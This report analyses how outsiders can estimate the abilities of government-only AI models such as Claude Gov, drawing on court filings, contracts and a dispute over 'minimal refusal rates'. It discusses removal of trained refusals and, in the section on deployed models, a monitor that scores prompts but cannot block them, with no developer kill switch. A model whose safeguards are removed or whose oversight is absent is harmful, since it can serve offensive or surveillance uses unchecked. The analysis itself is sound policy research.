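# Estimating what government-only versions of AI models can do

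## What a government-only model is and what outsiders can estimate

Several AI companies offer one edition of their models to anyone with an account and another only to defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for people who work in classified environments (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Mil to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, also carries government editions of Google's Gemini and of Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company.

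A government version is a model altered or configured for government customers and closed to the public. Its public base model is the generally available model that the company probably built it from or, if that can't be identified, the most closely related public model. Companies do not always name the base model, and Anthropic did not name one when it announced Claude Gov. Outsiders want to know how much more or less a government version can do than public models.

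### How a model is made

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During the main training run, the developer feeds it trillions of fragments of text. The network predicts each fragment from the text before it, and the software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. This training gives the model most of its general command of language, facts and computer code.

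After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The developer may also train the model to use tools such as a search engine. Most developers also train the model to refuse certain requests. These trained refusals, together with filters and monitoring around the model, are its safeguards.

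A company can make a government version without repeating the main training run by changing a finished model's post-training, its safeguards or the system around it, all of which cost far less. This is probably the usual method, but that is an inference, because Anthropic described what its changes achieved but not how it made them.

### Five ways to differ from the public model

The simplest change is to make the model decline less often. A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, and a high rate is a nuisance to an analyst whose documents are all marked classified. Anthropic wrote that the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Fewer refusals don't make a model more capable, but they can raise its test score. Suppose a public model faces 100 hacking exercises, refuses 30 and solves 50 of the other 70, for a score of 50%. A version with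 the same skill and no refusals would score about 71%, provided the refused exercises are no harder than the rest. Someone who saw only the two scores would mistake the difference for a gain in ability. Getting past refusals is part of what evaluators call elicitation, which is work that makes a model show the full ability it already has.

Specialised training changes a model's parameters and therefore what it can do. A company might fine-tune a model on military reports, or on a dialect that is rare in public text, and the model might then do better on that material but no better, or slightly worse, on other tasks. The example on record is a plan that The Decoder reported in March 2026, relaying a story from MIT Technology Review. It said the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Engadget gave the same account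 in *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. According to The Decoder, models could until then read classified material but could not be trained on it.

AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT* fits poorly with that, because it describes classified training as already under way. It is an opinion piece by Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, published by an association of military communications professionals. In his account, the model trains first on unclassified military text and then on classified documents, on a system cut off from the internet. Cleared analysts then rank and correct its answers. But Stackpole names no model or agency. The March story is the better guide to the commercial suppliers' models because it relies on a defence official who was speaking about those suppliers. Neither account establishes whether such training has begun since.

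A model can use secret data without being trained on it. The usual method is retrieval, which supplies the data at the time of use. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a hypothetical analyst of Iraq who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Software searches a closed library of reports that the analyst is allowed to see and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers. The model writes an answer from them, and the system can then erase the exchange. The model itself is unchanged, but the system can answer a question that no public chatbot could. Connecting a model to tools such as a mailbox or a database also extends what it can do without changing its parameters. Agencies have a reason to prefer retrieval to training, because a model trained on secrets may disclose them to any user who finds the right prompt. Brian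 Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant has learned everything.

Agencies may get a model before or after the public does, which affects which model they have on a given day but not the model itself. In May 2026, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model before the public could, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By contrast, ChatGPT and Grok reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal only on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after it opened with Gemini alone, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

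An agency can also get more out of the same model by using more computing power on each task. The model can then write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which a checker picks the best. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts contain at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the true figure is lower, and the method works only where the checker can recognise a right answer. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a setting of this sort in the government edition of Grok, with "auto", "fast" and "expert" levels of reasoning. A private customer with enough money can buy extra computing too, so any advantage here comes from the agency's budget rather than from anything secret.

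### The capability gap

The capability gap is the difference between what a government version can do and what the best public model from any company can do. A government version may outperform the public model it was built on and still trail another company's. The gap also varies by task, so one version could be ahead at reading a rare dialect and behind at writing software.

A government-only model can be less capable than the version the public uses. An agency may be running last year's model, specialised training may have reduced the model's general ability, or the agency's network may lack tools that private users have. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported two remarks on this subject. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake to have relied on one supplier,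 whose model might not have "kept up with the frontier". An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home claimed to finish in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on the government's own systems.

The official attributed that factor-of-12 difference to the tools around the model. GenAI.mil offered no API (an interface that lets other programs call the model), no way to build agents that carry out multi-step work, and no link to the official's inbox. This is one person's estimate of their own productivity, and it compares two whole systems, not just the models inside them. It is still a reason not to assume that a closed model must be better.

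### Classified networks and why outsiders cannot test on them

US agencies keep information on separate computer networks according to how much harm a leak would do. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information, reproduced in the White House's *21st Century Government*, reserves the label Top Secret for information whose disclosure could be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Secret covers "serious damage", and Confidential covers lesser damage. The Pentagon also uses a scale of Impact Levels for cloud services, defined in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

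| Network | What it holds | Impact Level | Commercial AI on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Public information, and sensitive information below the secrecy labels | 2, 4 and 5 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, at Level 5 |
| Secret | Information up to Secret | 6 | Eight companies approved in May 2026 |
| Top Secret | The most sensitive military and intelligence information | 7 | The same eight companies |

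Level 7 does not appear in DISA's guide, which stops at Secret. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term", and DefenseScoop (2026) describes it as the standard for top secret data. The eight approved companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, but the Pentagon gave no date for when their models would start running on the classified networks. Claude was already running on those networks, inside the contractor Palantir's Maven software.

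An outside evaluator normally tests a model by sending it hundreds or thousands of questions over the internet and scoring the answers. A model on a classified network can't be reached this way. For Level 6, DISA accepts only government clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks. To use the model from inside such a network, an evaluator would need an agency's finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information, as the 2009 order requires. Someone who met all three conditions could run the tests but could not publish any result that the agency chose to classify.

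In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. In the same 96-page filing, according to Newsday, the company said that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military uses of its technology. Its statement also covers only the time after deployment. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon can test models beforehand, and it had said in 2025 that the Claude Gov models went through its usual safety testing. Scores for some government versions therefore very likely exist, but the Claude Gov announcement included none.

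Versions on unclassified networks are a little easier to learn about because their users talk to reporters, but they are hardly easier for outsiders to test. GenAI.mil, for example, is for the Pentagon's own workforce of about 3 million.

### Bounds, and the evidence for them

An analyst who cannot test a government-only model can still use evidence to rule out some levels of ability. The highest and lowest levels that remain are the upper and lower bounds. If the best public model scores 60 points on a test and the evidence places a government version between 55 and 75, the capability gap is between −5 and +15 points. Publishing only the midpoint, +5, would suggest that an outsider had measured the gap, and it would hide the fact that either model could be better. A range is more honest. It is also easier to correct, because a critic can accept the argument for one end and dispute the argument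 for the other.

The public base model is a safer starting point for the lower bound than the best public model, because a government can't always use what the public can. A model has to pass a security approval before it reaches a government network, and the official with the faster setup at home preferred a model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon had shut out altogether. The lower bound should also allow for some ability lost in the adaptation. The upper bound starts from the best model the company could have supplied, released or not, and adds the largest plausible gains from training, tools and computing power. It will usually be the less reliable of the two, because outsiders have no full list of unreleased models.

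Tests of public models are one of three sources of evidence for either bound. A government version is probably built from a public model, so these tests show what that model can do under known conditions, but not what anyone changed afterwards. Many tests report the percentage of tasks a model solves. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

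Outside researchers can measure how much post-training can improve a model by retraining open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These measurements don't show whether a supplier or an agency has done such training. Researchers can express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute would have produced the same improvement. A method with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

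Procurement and court records show who bought what, when and on which terms, but very little about how well the product performs. The sums are easy to misread because press reports tend to give a contract's ceiling, which is the most it may pay, rather than its obligation, which is the money committed so far. The awards of "up to $200 million" that Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions for OpenAI and Grok's maker are ceilings. Some deals are other transaction agreements, a type of US contract that falls outside the ordinary procurement rules and that agencies often use for prototypes. Neither the ceiling nor the type of contract shows whether any of the money paid for training a model.

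## Claude Gov: what the company's statements and court filings reveal

Outsiders know more about Claude Gov than about most government versions because Anthropic announced it publicly and, nine months later, sued the Pentagon. The announcement is a few paragraphs of marketing. The lawsuit added a long complaint, sworn declarations and two court rulings. It also gave the Pentagon, which had used the models, an opportunity and good reason to correct Anthropic's account. None of this material includes a test score, so it helps an analyst judge what kinds of difference to expect but gives little indication of their size.

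### Four claims and no scores

In June 2025 Anthropic claimed that the Claude Gov models refused less when handling classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, were more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreted cybersecurity data better. These claims mix willingness (whether a model attempts a request), knowledge (what it has learned about a subject, such as the vocabulary of a dialect) and skill (how well it works through a problem). Of the three, a gain in skill is the most likely to carry over to new tasks.

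| Claimed improvement | Main kind | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals with classified material | Willingness | Higher scores on tasks that public Claude declines, none elsewhere |
| Better understanding of intelligence and defence documents | Knowledge | Gains on similar documents |
| Greater proficiency in certain languages and dialects | Knowledge, some skill | Gains in reading and translating them |
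| Better interpretation of cybersecurity data | Skill, some knowledge | Gains in analysing attacks, perhaps in carrying them out |

This sorting of the claims is an inference, because Anthropic did not describe the training or the tests behind them. Only the cybersecurity claim is mainly about skill, and Anthropic limited it to reading data better "for intelligence analysis". The company did not claim that Claude Gov was better than public Claude at breaking into computers, writing software or reasoning in general.

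Anthropic also did not say which models the Claude Gov models had improved on. It presumably meant the public Claude models of early 2025, and public models have become much more capable since.

The announcement also claimed that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as every other Claude model. A model trained to refuse less should still score differently on any test that counts refusals, and Anthropic published nothing that shows how large the difference is. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, describes the testing more loosely as "rigorous" and "consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI", without the word "same". The change may only be a lawyer's paraphrase.

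### What fewer refusals do to a score

Of the four claims, only the first lends itself to calculation. The earlier example, in which a model refused 30 of 100 hacking exercises, is one case of a general rule. Suppose a public model refuses a share *r* of the tasks in a test and succeeds at a share *p* of those it attempts. Its score is then:

score = (1 − *r*) × *p*

If the supplier removes the refusals and changes nothing else, the score rises to *p*. With *r* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, though the model has gained no new skill.

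The formerly refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others. If the model succeeds at a share *q* of them, the new score is (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*. In the example, the score is 0.30 + 0.4*q*, which ranges from 0.30 to 0.70. Developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and fully carrying out such a request is often harder than answering a question about it, so *q* may well be lower than *p*. If *q* is 0.25, the score rises only to 0.40.

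This matters to anyone who obtains a government version's score, for instance through a leak. Suppose the score is 0.60, against 0.30 for the public model. If *q* is 0.5, removing refusals accounts for 0.20 of the difference, and better training or tools must explain the other 0.10. If *q* is 0.75, removing refusals accounts for the whole difference. An analyst would have to know how hard the refused tasks were before crediting any of the gain to training.

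Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov refuses less but gave no rate, so *r* may not be zero. If *r* fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in the example, the score would be 0.45. The subject of the test matters even more. Public models rarely refuse ordinary mathematics or programming tasks, so *r* is close to zero there and removing refusals adds almost nothing to the score. The effect should be largest in hacking, weapons and intelligence work, where public models refuse most.

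The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the one government case on record, though without numbers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. After Anthropic heard of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency had been getting less from Claude than the model was capable of, and nothing in the order suggests that the fix gave the model new abilities.

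### What the complaint added

The lawsuit grew out of a contract negotiation. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human oversight. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued on March 9, filing in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

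In the complaint, Anthropic referred to "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Anthropic had not named fine-tuning as the method in its announcement. The phrase supports the view that the company adapted a finished model rather than repeating the main training run, although it could refer to an earlier classified model instead of Claude Gov.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, mentions that earlier model in a sworn declaration. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, an openly partisan commentary posted on LessWrong in March 2026, paraphrases him as saying that Anthropic employees with security clearances first fine-tuned a Claude Sonnet model for classified work, and that the company later developed Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense. Since Anthropic was paying for Claude Gov itself, it had good reason to use fine-tuning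 again because it was cheaper.

The dates slightly narrow down which public model Claude Gov was based on. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that government customers could already use Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud before the announcement. The district court recorded that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, so the first version cannot derive from a model Anthropic finished after that month. The most likely base is a Sonnet model from 2024 or very early 2025. Later versions may have come from later models, but no public document lists them.

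When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it restricted access to people working in classified environments, but Lin wrote that an August 2025 deal would deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. Either the company widened access within two months or the name covers more than one product. An analyst who reads that an agency uses Claude Gov therefore can't be sure which model the agency has.

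Anthropic's announcement said that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests involving classified information, and its complaint added requests involving military operations and threat analysis. So the lower refusal rate probably extends to subjects that the public model often refuses, and the arithmetic above applies to more than document handling.

The usage terms differ too. An addendum lets government customers analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the civilian terms forbid. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the court's order. Lin found that the remaining restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The model may be able to do things the contract forbids,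 so the terms give no reason to lower the upper bound.

Claude Gov's capacity for lethal autonomous warfare is harder to estimate, because Anthropic told the court that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for this use and had not developed Claude Gov for it. A general model may still be able to do parts of the job, such as recognising vehicles or planning a route, without any training for war. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. This is a judgement about how often all such systems fail, and it does not establish what Claude Gov can do on a good attempt.

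Anthropic also wrote in the complaint that in 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. It did not disclose which model was used, what was tested or the result. Since the test took place before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the model was quite possibly a public one, in which case the classified part was the questions. The test shows that a developer and an agency can evaluate a model together in a classified setting, but not that they ever did so with Claude Gov.

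### Whether Anthropic can see or change a deployed model

Much of the litigation concerned what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivering it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, argued that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that Claude could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The government repeated the first point in its March filing, saying Anthropic might act "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026), which carried the AFP news agency's report.

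Ramasamy denied this under oath in March, and Anthropic told the appeals court much the same a month later. He compared the company to a chef who can't change a cake's recipe after serving it. By his account, changing the model means making a new one, which the Pentagon's reviewers inspect before anyone uses it.

By August the government had largely stopped contesting this account. The district court relied on a later declaration, which the government did not rebut, and found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A deployed model does not change on its own. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before approving it. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring system that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the system can't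 block anything.

The Pentagon fell back on the argument that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery. This argument is compatible with everything Ramasamy declared, and it persuaded a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, answered the "kill switch" point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny is a little-known news site, but it quotes the opinion at length.

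The frozen model makes capability easier to estimate, because its own abilities stay fixed until it is replaced. In the meantime, only the tools, data and computing power around it can raise performance. An estimate should therefore refer to a version and a date. If an agency goes a year without a replacement while public models improve, the capability gap will shrink or turn negative even though nothing has changed at the agency.

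Anthropic's lack of access also weakens its own evidence. Because Anthropic can't see the prompts, it learns how its model performs on classified work from its customers or from exercises it builds itself. It told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers, but that feedback is limited to what those customers chose to share.

Better measurements exist, but their results are not public. According to Lin, the Pentagon and the cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with "model baselines" and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. If one of the baselines was a public model, someone in the government has already measured part of the capability gap.

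### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside the designation under the first of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that even the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law covers any supplier who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

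On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

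The disagreement is much more about law than about Claude. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and Bot Mutiny reports no finding that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. The factual record is therefore likely to remain useful as evidence whichever side finally wins.

### How far to trust the statements

Marketing is the weakest of these sources for estimating the size of any improvement. A company promises almost nothing by calling a model "enhanced" or "improved", and no reader outside government could check the claim. The announcement is better evidence of what Anthropic set out to change, since its customers would have noticed if the models did not handle classified documents at all.

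In its complaint, Anthropic had to persuade a judge that the government had punished a valued and harmless supplier, so it had a motive to stress how useful Claude was, how little control Anthropic had and how unready the technology was for autonomous weapons. Claims that conflict with the company's reputation for caution deserve more trust, because a developer known for safety gains little public credit by admitting that a version of its model refuses fewer requests about military operations, or by agreeing to terms that permit offensive hacking.

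The witnesses could be punished for lying in their sworn declarations, but no lawyer had cross-examined them when Lin first ruled in March, and her August decision rested on written evidence. In that decision, "undisputed" means that the government offered no contrary evidence. The Pentagon ran the models and took part in testing them, so its silence on how deployment works strongly supports Anthropic's account. Its silence on how Anthropic trained Claude Gov adds little, because it had no comparable view of the training.

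Officials in a dispute with Anthropic still praised Claude. Hegseth spoke of its "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24, three days before he announced the designation. Anthropic also quoted an unnamed senior official who had told Axios that competing models "are just behind" in specialised government applications. Because these officials opposed the company, their praise is better evidence than its own claims would be, and it suggests that in early 2026 Claude was at least competitive with other suppliers' models for such work. But the unnamed official was comparing Claude with competing models, not Claude Gov with public Claude. Claude was also reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time, so some of its lead may have come from already being installed.

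The case concerned trust, speech and control, so neither side needed to prove how capable Claude Gov was, and benchmark scores would not have helped either of them. The administrative record, which the government compiled to justify its decision, does not discuss the Pentagon's ability to test the models before deployment.

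## The Pentagon's AI contracts: what procurement records reveal

Anthropic's lawsuit produced a detailed account of one supplier, and procurement records also cover its competitors. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Musk's company, the maker of Grok) to build prototypes of military AI tools. Award notices appeared immediately, followed by entries in spending databases. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* made more of the paperwork public, drawing on over 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

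### Award notices and the size of the deals

The Pentagon announces its larger contracts in a daily public notice. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives OpenAI's agreement a value of $200,000,000, of which the government obligated $1,999,998 at the time of award. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives the same figures for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase. Together, the four agreements had ceilings totaling $800 million and obligations of just under $8 million, or 1% of that total.

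Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported both the obligation and the ceiling but contrasted the deal with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread their payments over many years and guarantee only a small part of them. The contrast had some basis, since the notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026. Later records make the deal look much more like the others. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal spending data, lists the agreement (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*) with a potential value of $1,999,999 as of March 31, 2026. In more than nine months, the value had risen by one dollar and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

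The $200 million appears in that entry only where HigherGov copies the original notice, probably because the rest of the ceiling depended on later orders. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) described the four companies as competing for task orders, which are individual requests for work under a broader agreement. Until the Pentagon places an order, the ceiling allows spending but does not require it.

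An analyst who treats the $200 million as a training budget and converts it into computing power overstates the money committed at award by a factor of 100. The amount committed suggests that the Pentagon was not paying OpenAI for large-scale training under this agreement in its first nine months, but it does not limit what OpenAI itself spent. Breaking Defense noted that even the full $200 million would equal 2% of the $10 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The amount committed equals 0.02%, and a company hoping for much larger government sales could easily spend more than that from its own funds.

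A contract's ceiling is more informative when it changes. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale AI, a data company backed by Meta, a $500 million deal, five times the size of their September 2025 deal. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Dan Tadross, who runs the company's public sector business, as saying the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract. If so, the increase reflects real demand for the company's services, though it doesn't show how good they are.

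A search of contract records for "xAI" would miss the company's July award, because the notice lists AIQ Phase and never mentions xAI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the awards, named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the recipients on the same day as the notice (CDAO, 2025), so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase* dates the company's founding to May 2024 and its federal registration to July 2025, the month of the award.

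The listed places of performance are no more reliable as a guide to where models are trained. The June notice placed most of OpenAI's work in the Washington area, whereas the database entry gives Las Vegas, about 2,000 miles away, and the computers used for training may be in neither place.

Short contract descriptions can also be misread. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, signed an agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. The agreement is worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated, which is more than the $200 million deal had obligated at award. The money probably pays for teaching staff to use OpenAI's products, because the product code on the record, U012, belongs to the federal category for education and training services. Without that code, the description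 could be mistaken for evidence that OpenAI was training a model for military hackers.

### Why prototype agreements leave few traces

All four 2025 deals are other transaction agreements, so many ordinary procurement rules do not apply to them. The notices also call them "fixed amount" agreements, meaning the government pays a set sum whatever the work costs the supplier.

Both features reduce what an outsider can learn. When the price is fixed, the government has less need for a record of what the supplier spends. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how contractors measure and report their costs. If OpenAI spent $50 million on computing to adapt a model, the contract file might not mention it, in which case no freedom-of-information request could recover the figure.

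The Pentagon can also buy a successful prototype under a separate contract without holding a new competition. In an example from outside AI, the June 16 notice shows that Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, received a follow-on contract of up to $96 million for wireless networks used by civilian mariners. An analyst who tracked only the number on OpenAI's prototype agreement would miss such a purchase.

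### What the statements of work ask for

The statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the supplier must do, is the record most likely to mention changes to a model. The documents that The Intercept obtained show that the four companies agreed to very similar work in 2025, developing prototypes that would improve military advantage or decision-making in areas from logistics to "warfighting".

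Each agreement has an information-sharing provision that lets the Pentagon give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", briefings on missions and threats, and plans for its future use of AI. The companies in turn brief the Pentagon on topics such as their models' performance. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would take part in simulated crises with officials.

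The benchmark data are the most relevant to capability. A benchmark is a set of tasks that can be scored, so the provision indicates that by mid-2025 the Pentagon had, or expected to have, its own tests for language models. A company could use such data to find out where its model fails. It could also train the model on the tasks, which would make later scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 55% of 1,000 military questions correctly, and the company then trains it on 800 of them. If the model then scores 90% on those 800, it might only have memorised the answers. The other 200 questions would give a fairer measure, provided the model hadn't been trained on them or on close copies. The provision permits the Pentagon to share this material, but the published passages don't show whether it did or how any company used it.

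According to the contracts, the Pentagon hoped this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refinement could mean retraining a model for the Pentagon, which would change its abilities. It could equally mean improving the instructions and tools around an unchanged model. A company might also apply what it learned to its next general model. The public would then get the improvement too, and the capability gap would not widen.

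The companies' statements from July 2025 make some customisation likely. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that OpenAI was supplying custom national security variants and that Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon teams to "fine-tune outputs on department data". Anthropic may have meant training, but people also use "fine-tune" loosely for any adjustment. If it did mean training, the data were probably unclassified, since The Decoder reported in March 2026 that training on classified data was still only under discussion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* adds that Google offered its specialised chips "for training AI models", which would give the Pentagon somewhere to train a model but doesn't show that it trained one.

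Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents seemed to be the first to describe in detail how far the leading AI companies collaborate with the Pentagon. They indicate close collaboration but reveal much less about its results, because a company can hold briefings and exercises for a year without making its model any better at military work.

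The contracts also required the companies to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. The same objection applies to the briefings on model performance. A supplier that wants another contract has a reason to choose flattering tests, so even an official who has read every briefing may overestimate what the model can do.

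### Amendments, redactions and embedded engineers

A series of contract amendments can show where a project is heading. Later versions of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

An analyst can infer that the project grew, but the redactions are not evidence of a powerful secret model, since the government could withhold a training course or a price list on the same grounds. The spending record for OpenAI is also of little help. It includes changes up to the end of March 2026, after the company and the Pentagon had expanded their agreement, but the recorded value rose by only a dollar. Either the government paid for the additional work in some other way, or it had not yet committed the money, or OpenAI did the work without further payment.

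An amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, 2026 is more legible, although its "System Oversight" section is fully redacted. The contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Such engineers can connect a model to an agency's databases, write better instructions for it and find out why it fails at a task, so testing only the public model could underestimate what the government system can do.

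### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document concerns how often OpenAI's model should decline a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the released files included an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, which sought a custom AI tool with "minimal refusal rates".

The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the files it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government signed another document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that the company agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

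Before publishing, The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department attorney who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit replied that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then got in touch and suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

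The Pentagon and OpenAI both say the document was a draft. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed the agreement.

OpenAI and The Intercept agree that the Pentagon wanted a model that refused as little as possible, but it is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause. The scope of the request, the missing draft markings and the lawyer's first answer all support The Intercept's reading. The February signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because a draft and a final text of the same amendment could both carry the number P00003. The lawyer's reversal could reflect an honest mistake or a client's embarrassment. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying the clause, and The Intercept discloses its own conflict of interest, a copyright suit against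 OpenAI. A copy of the executed P00003 with that page unredacted would probably settle the question.

Whether a contract clause requires "minimal" refusals matters less for estimating capability than the headlines suggest. The word "minimal" doesn't specify a refusal rate, and OpenAI could have lowered the rate without such a clause. Fewer refusals also can't raise a test score by more than *r*, the share of tasks that the public model refuses. If the public model refuses 10% of a set of military planning tasks, reducing refusals can raise the score by at most 10 percentage points.

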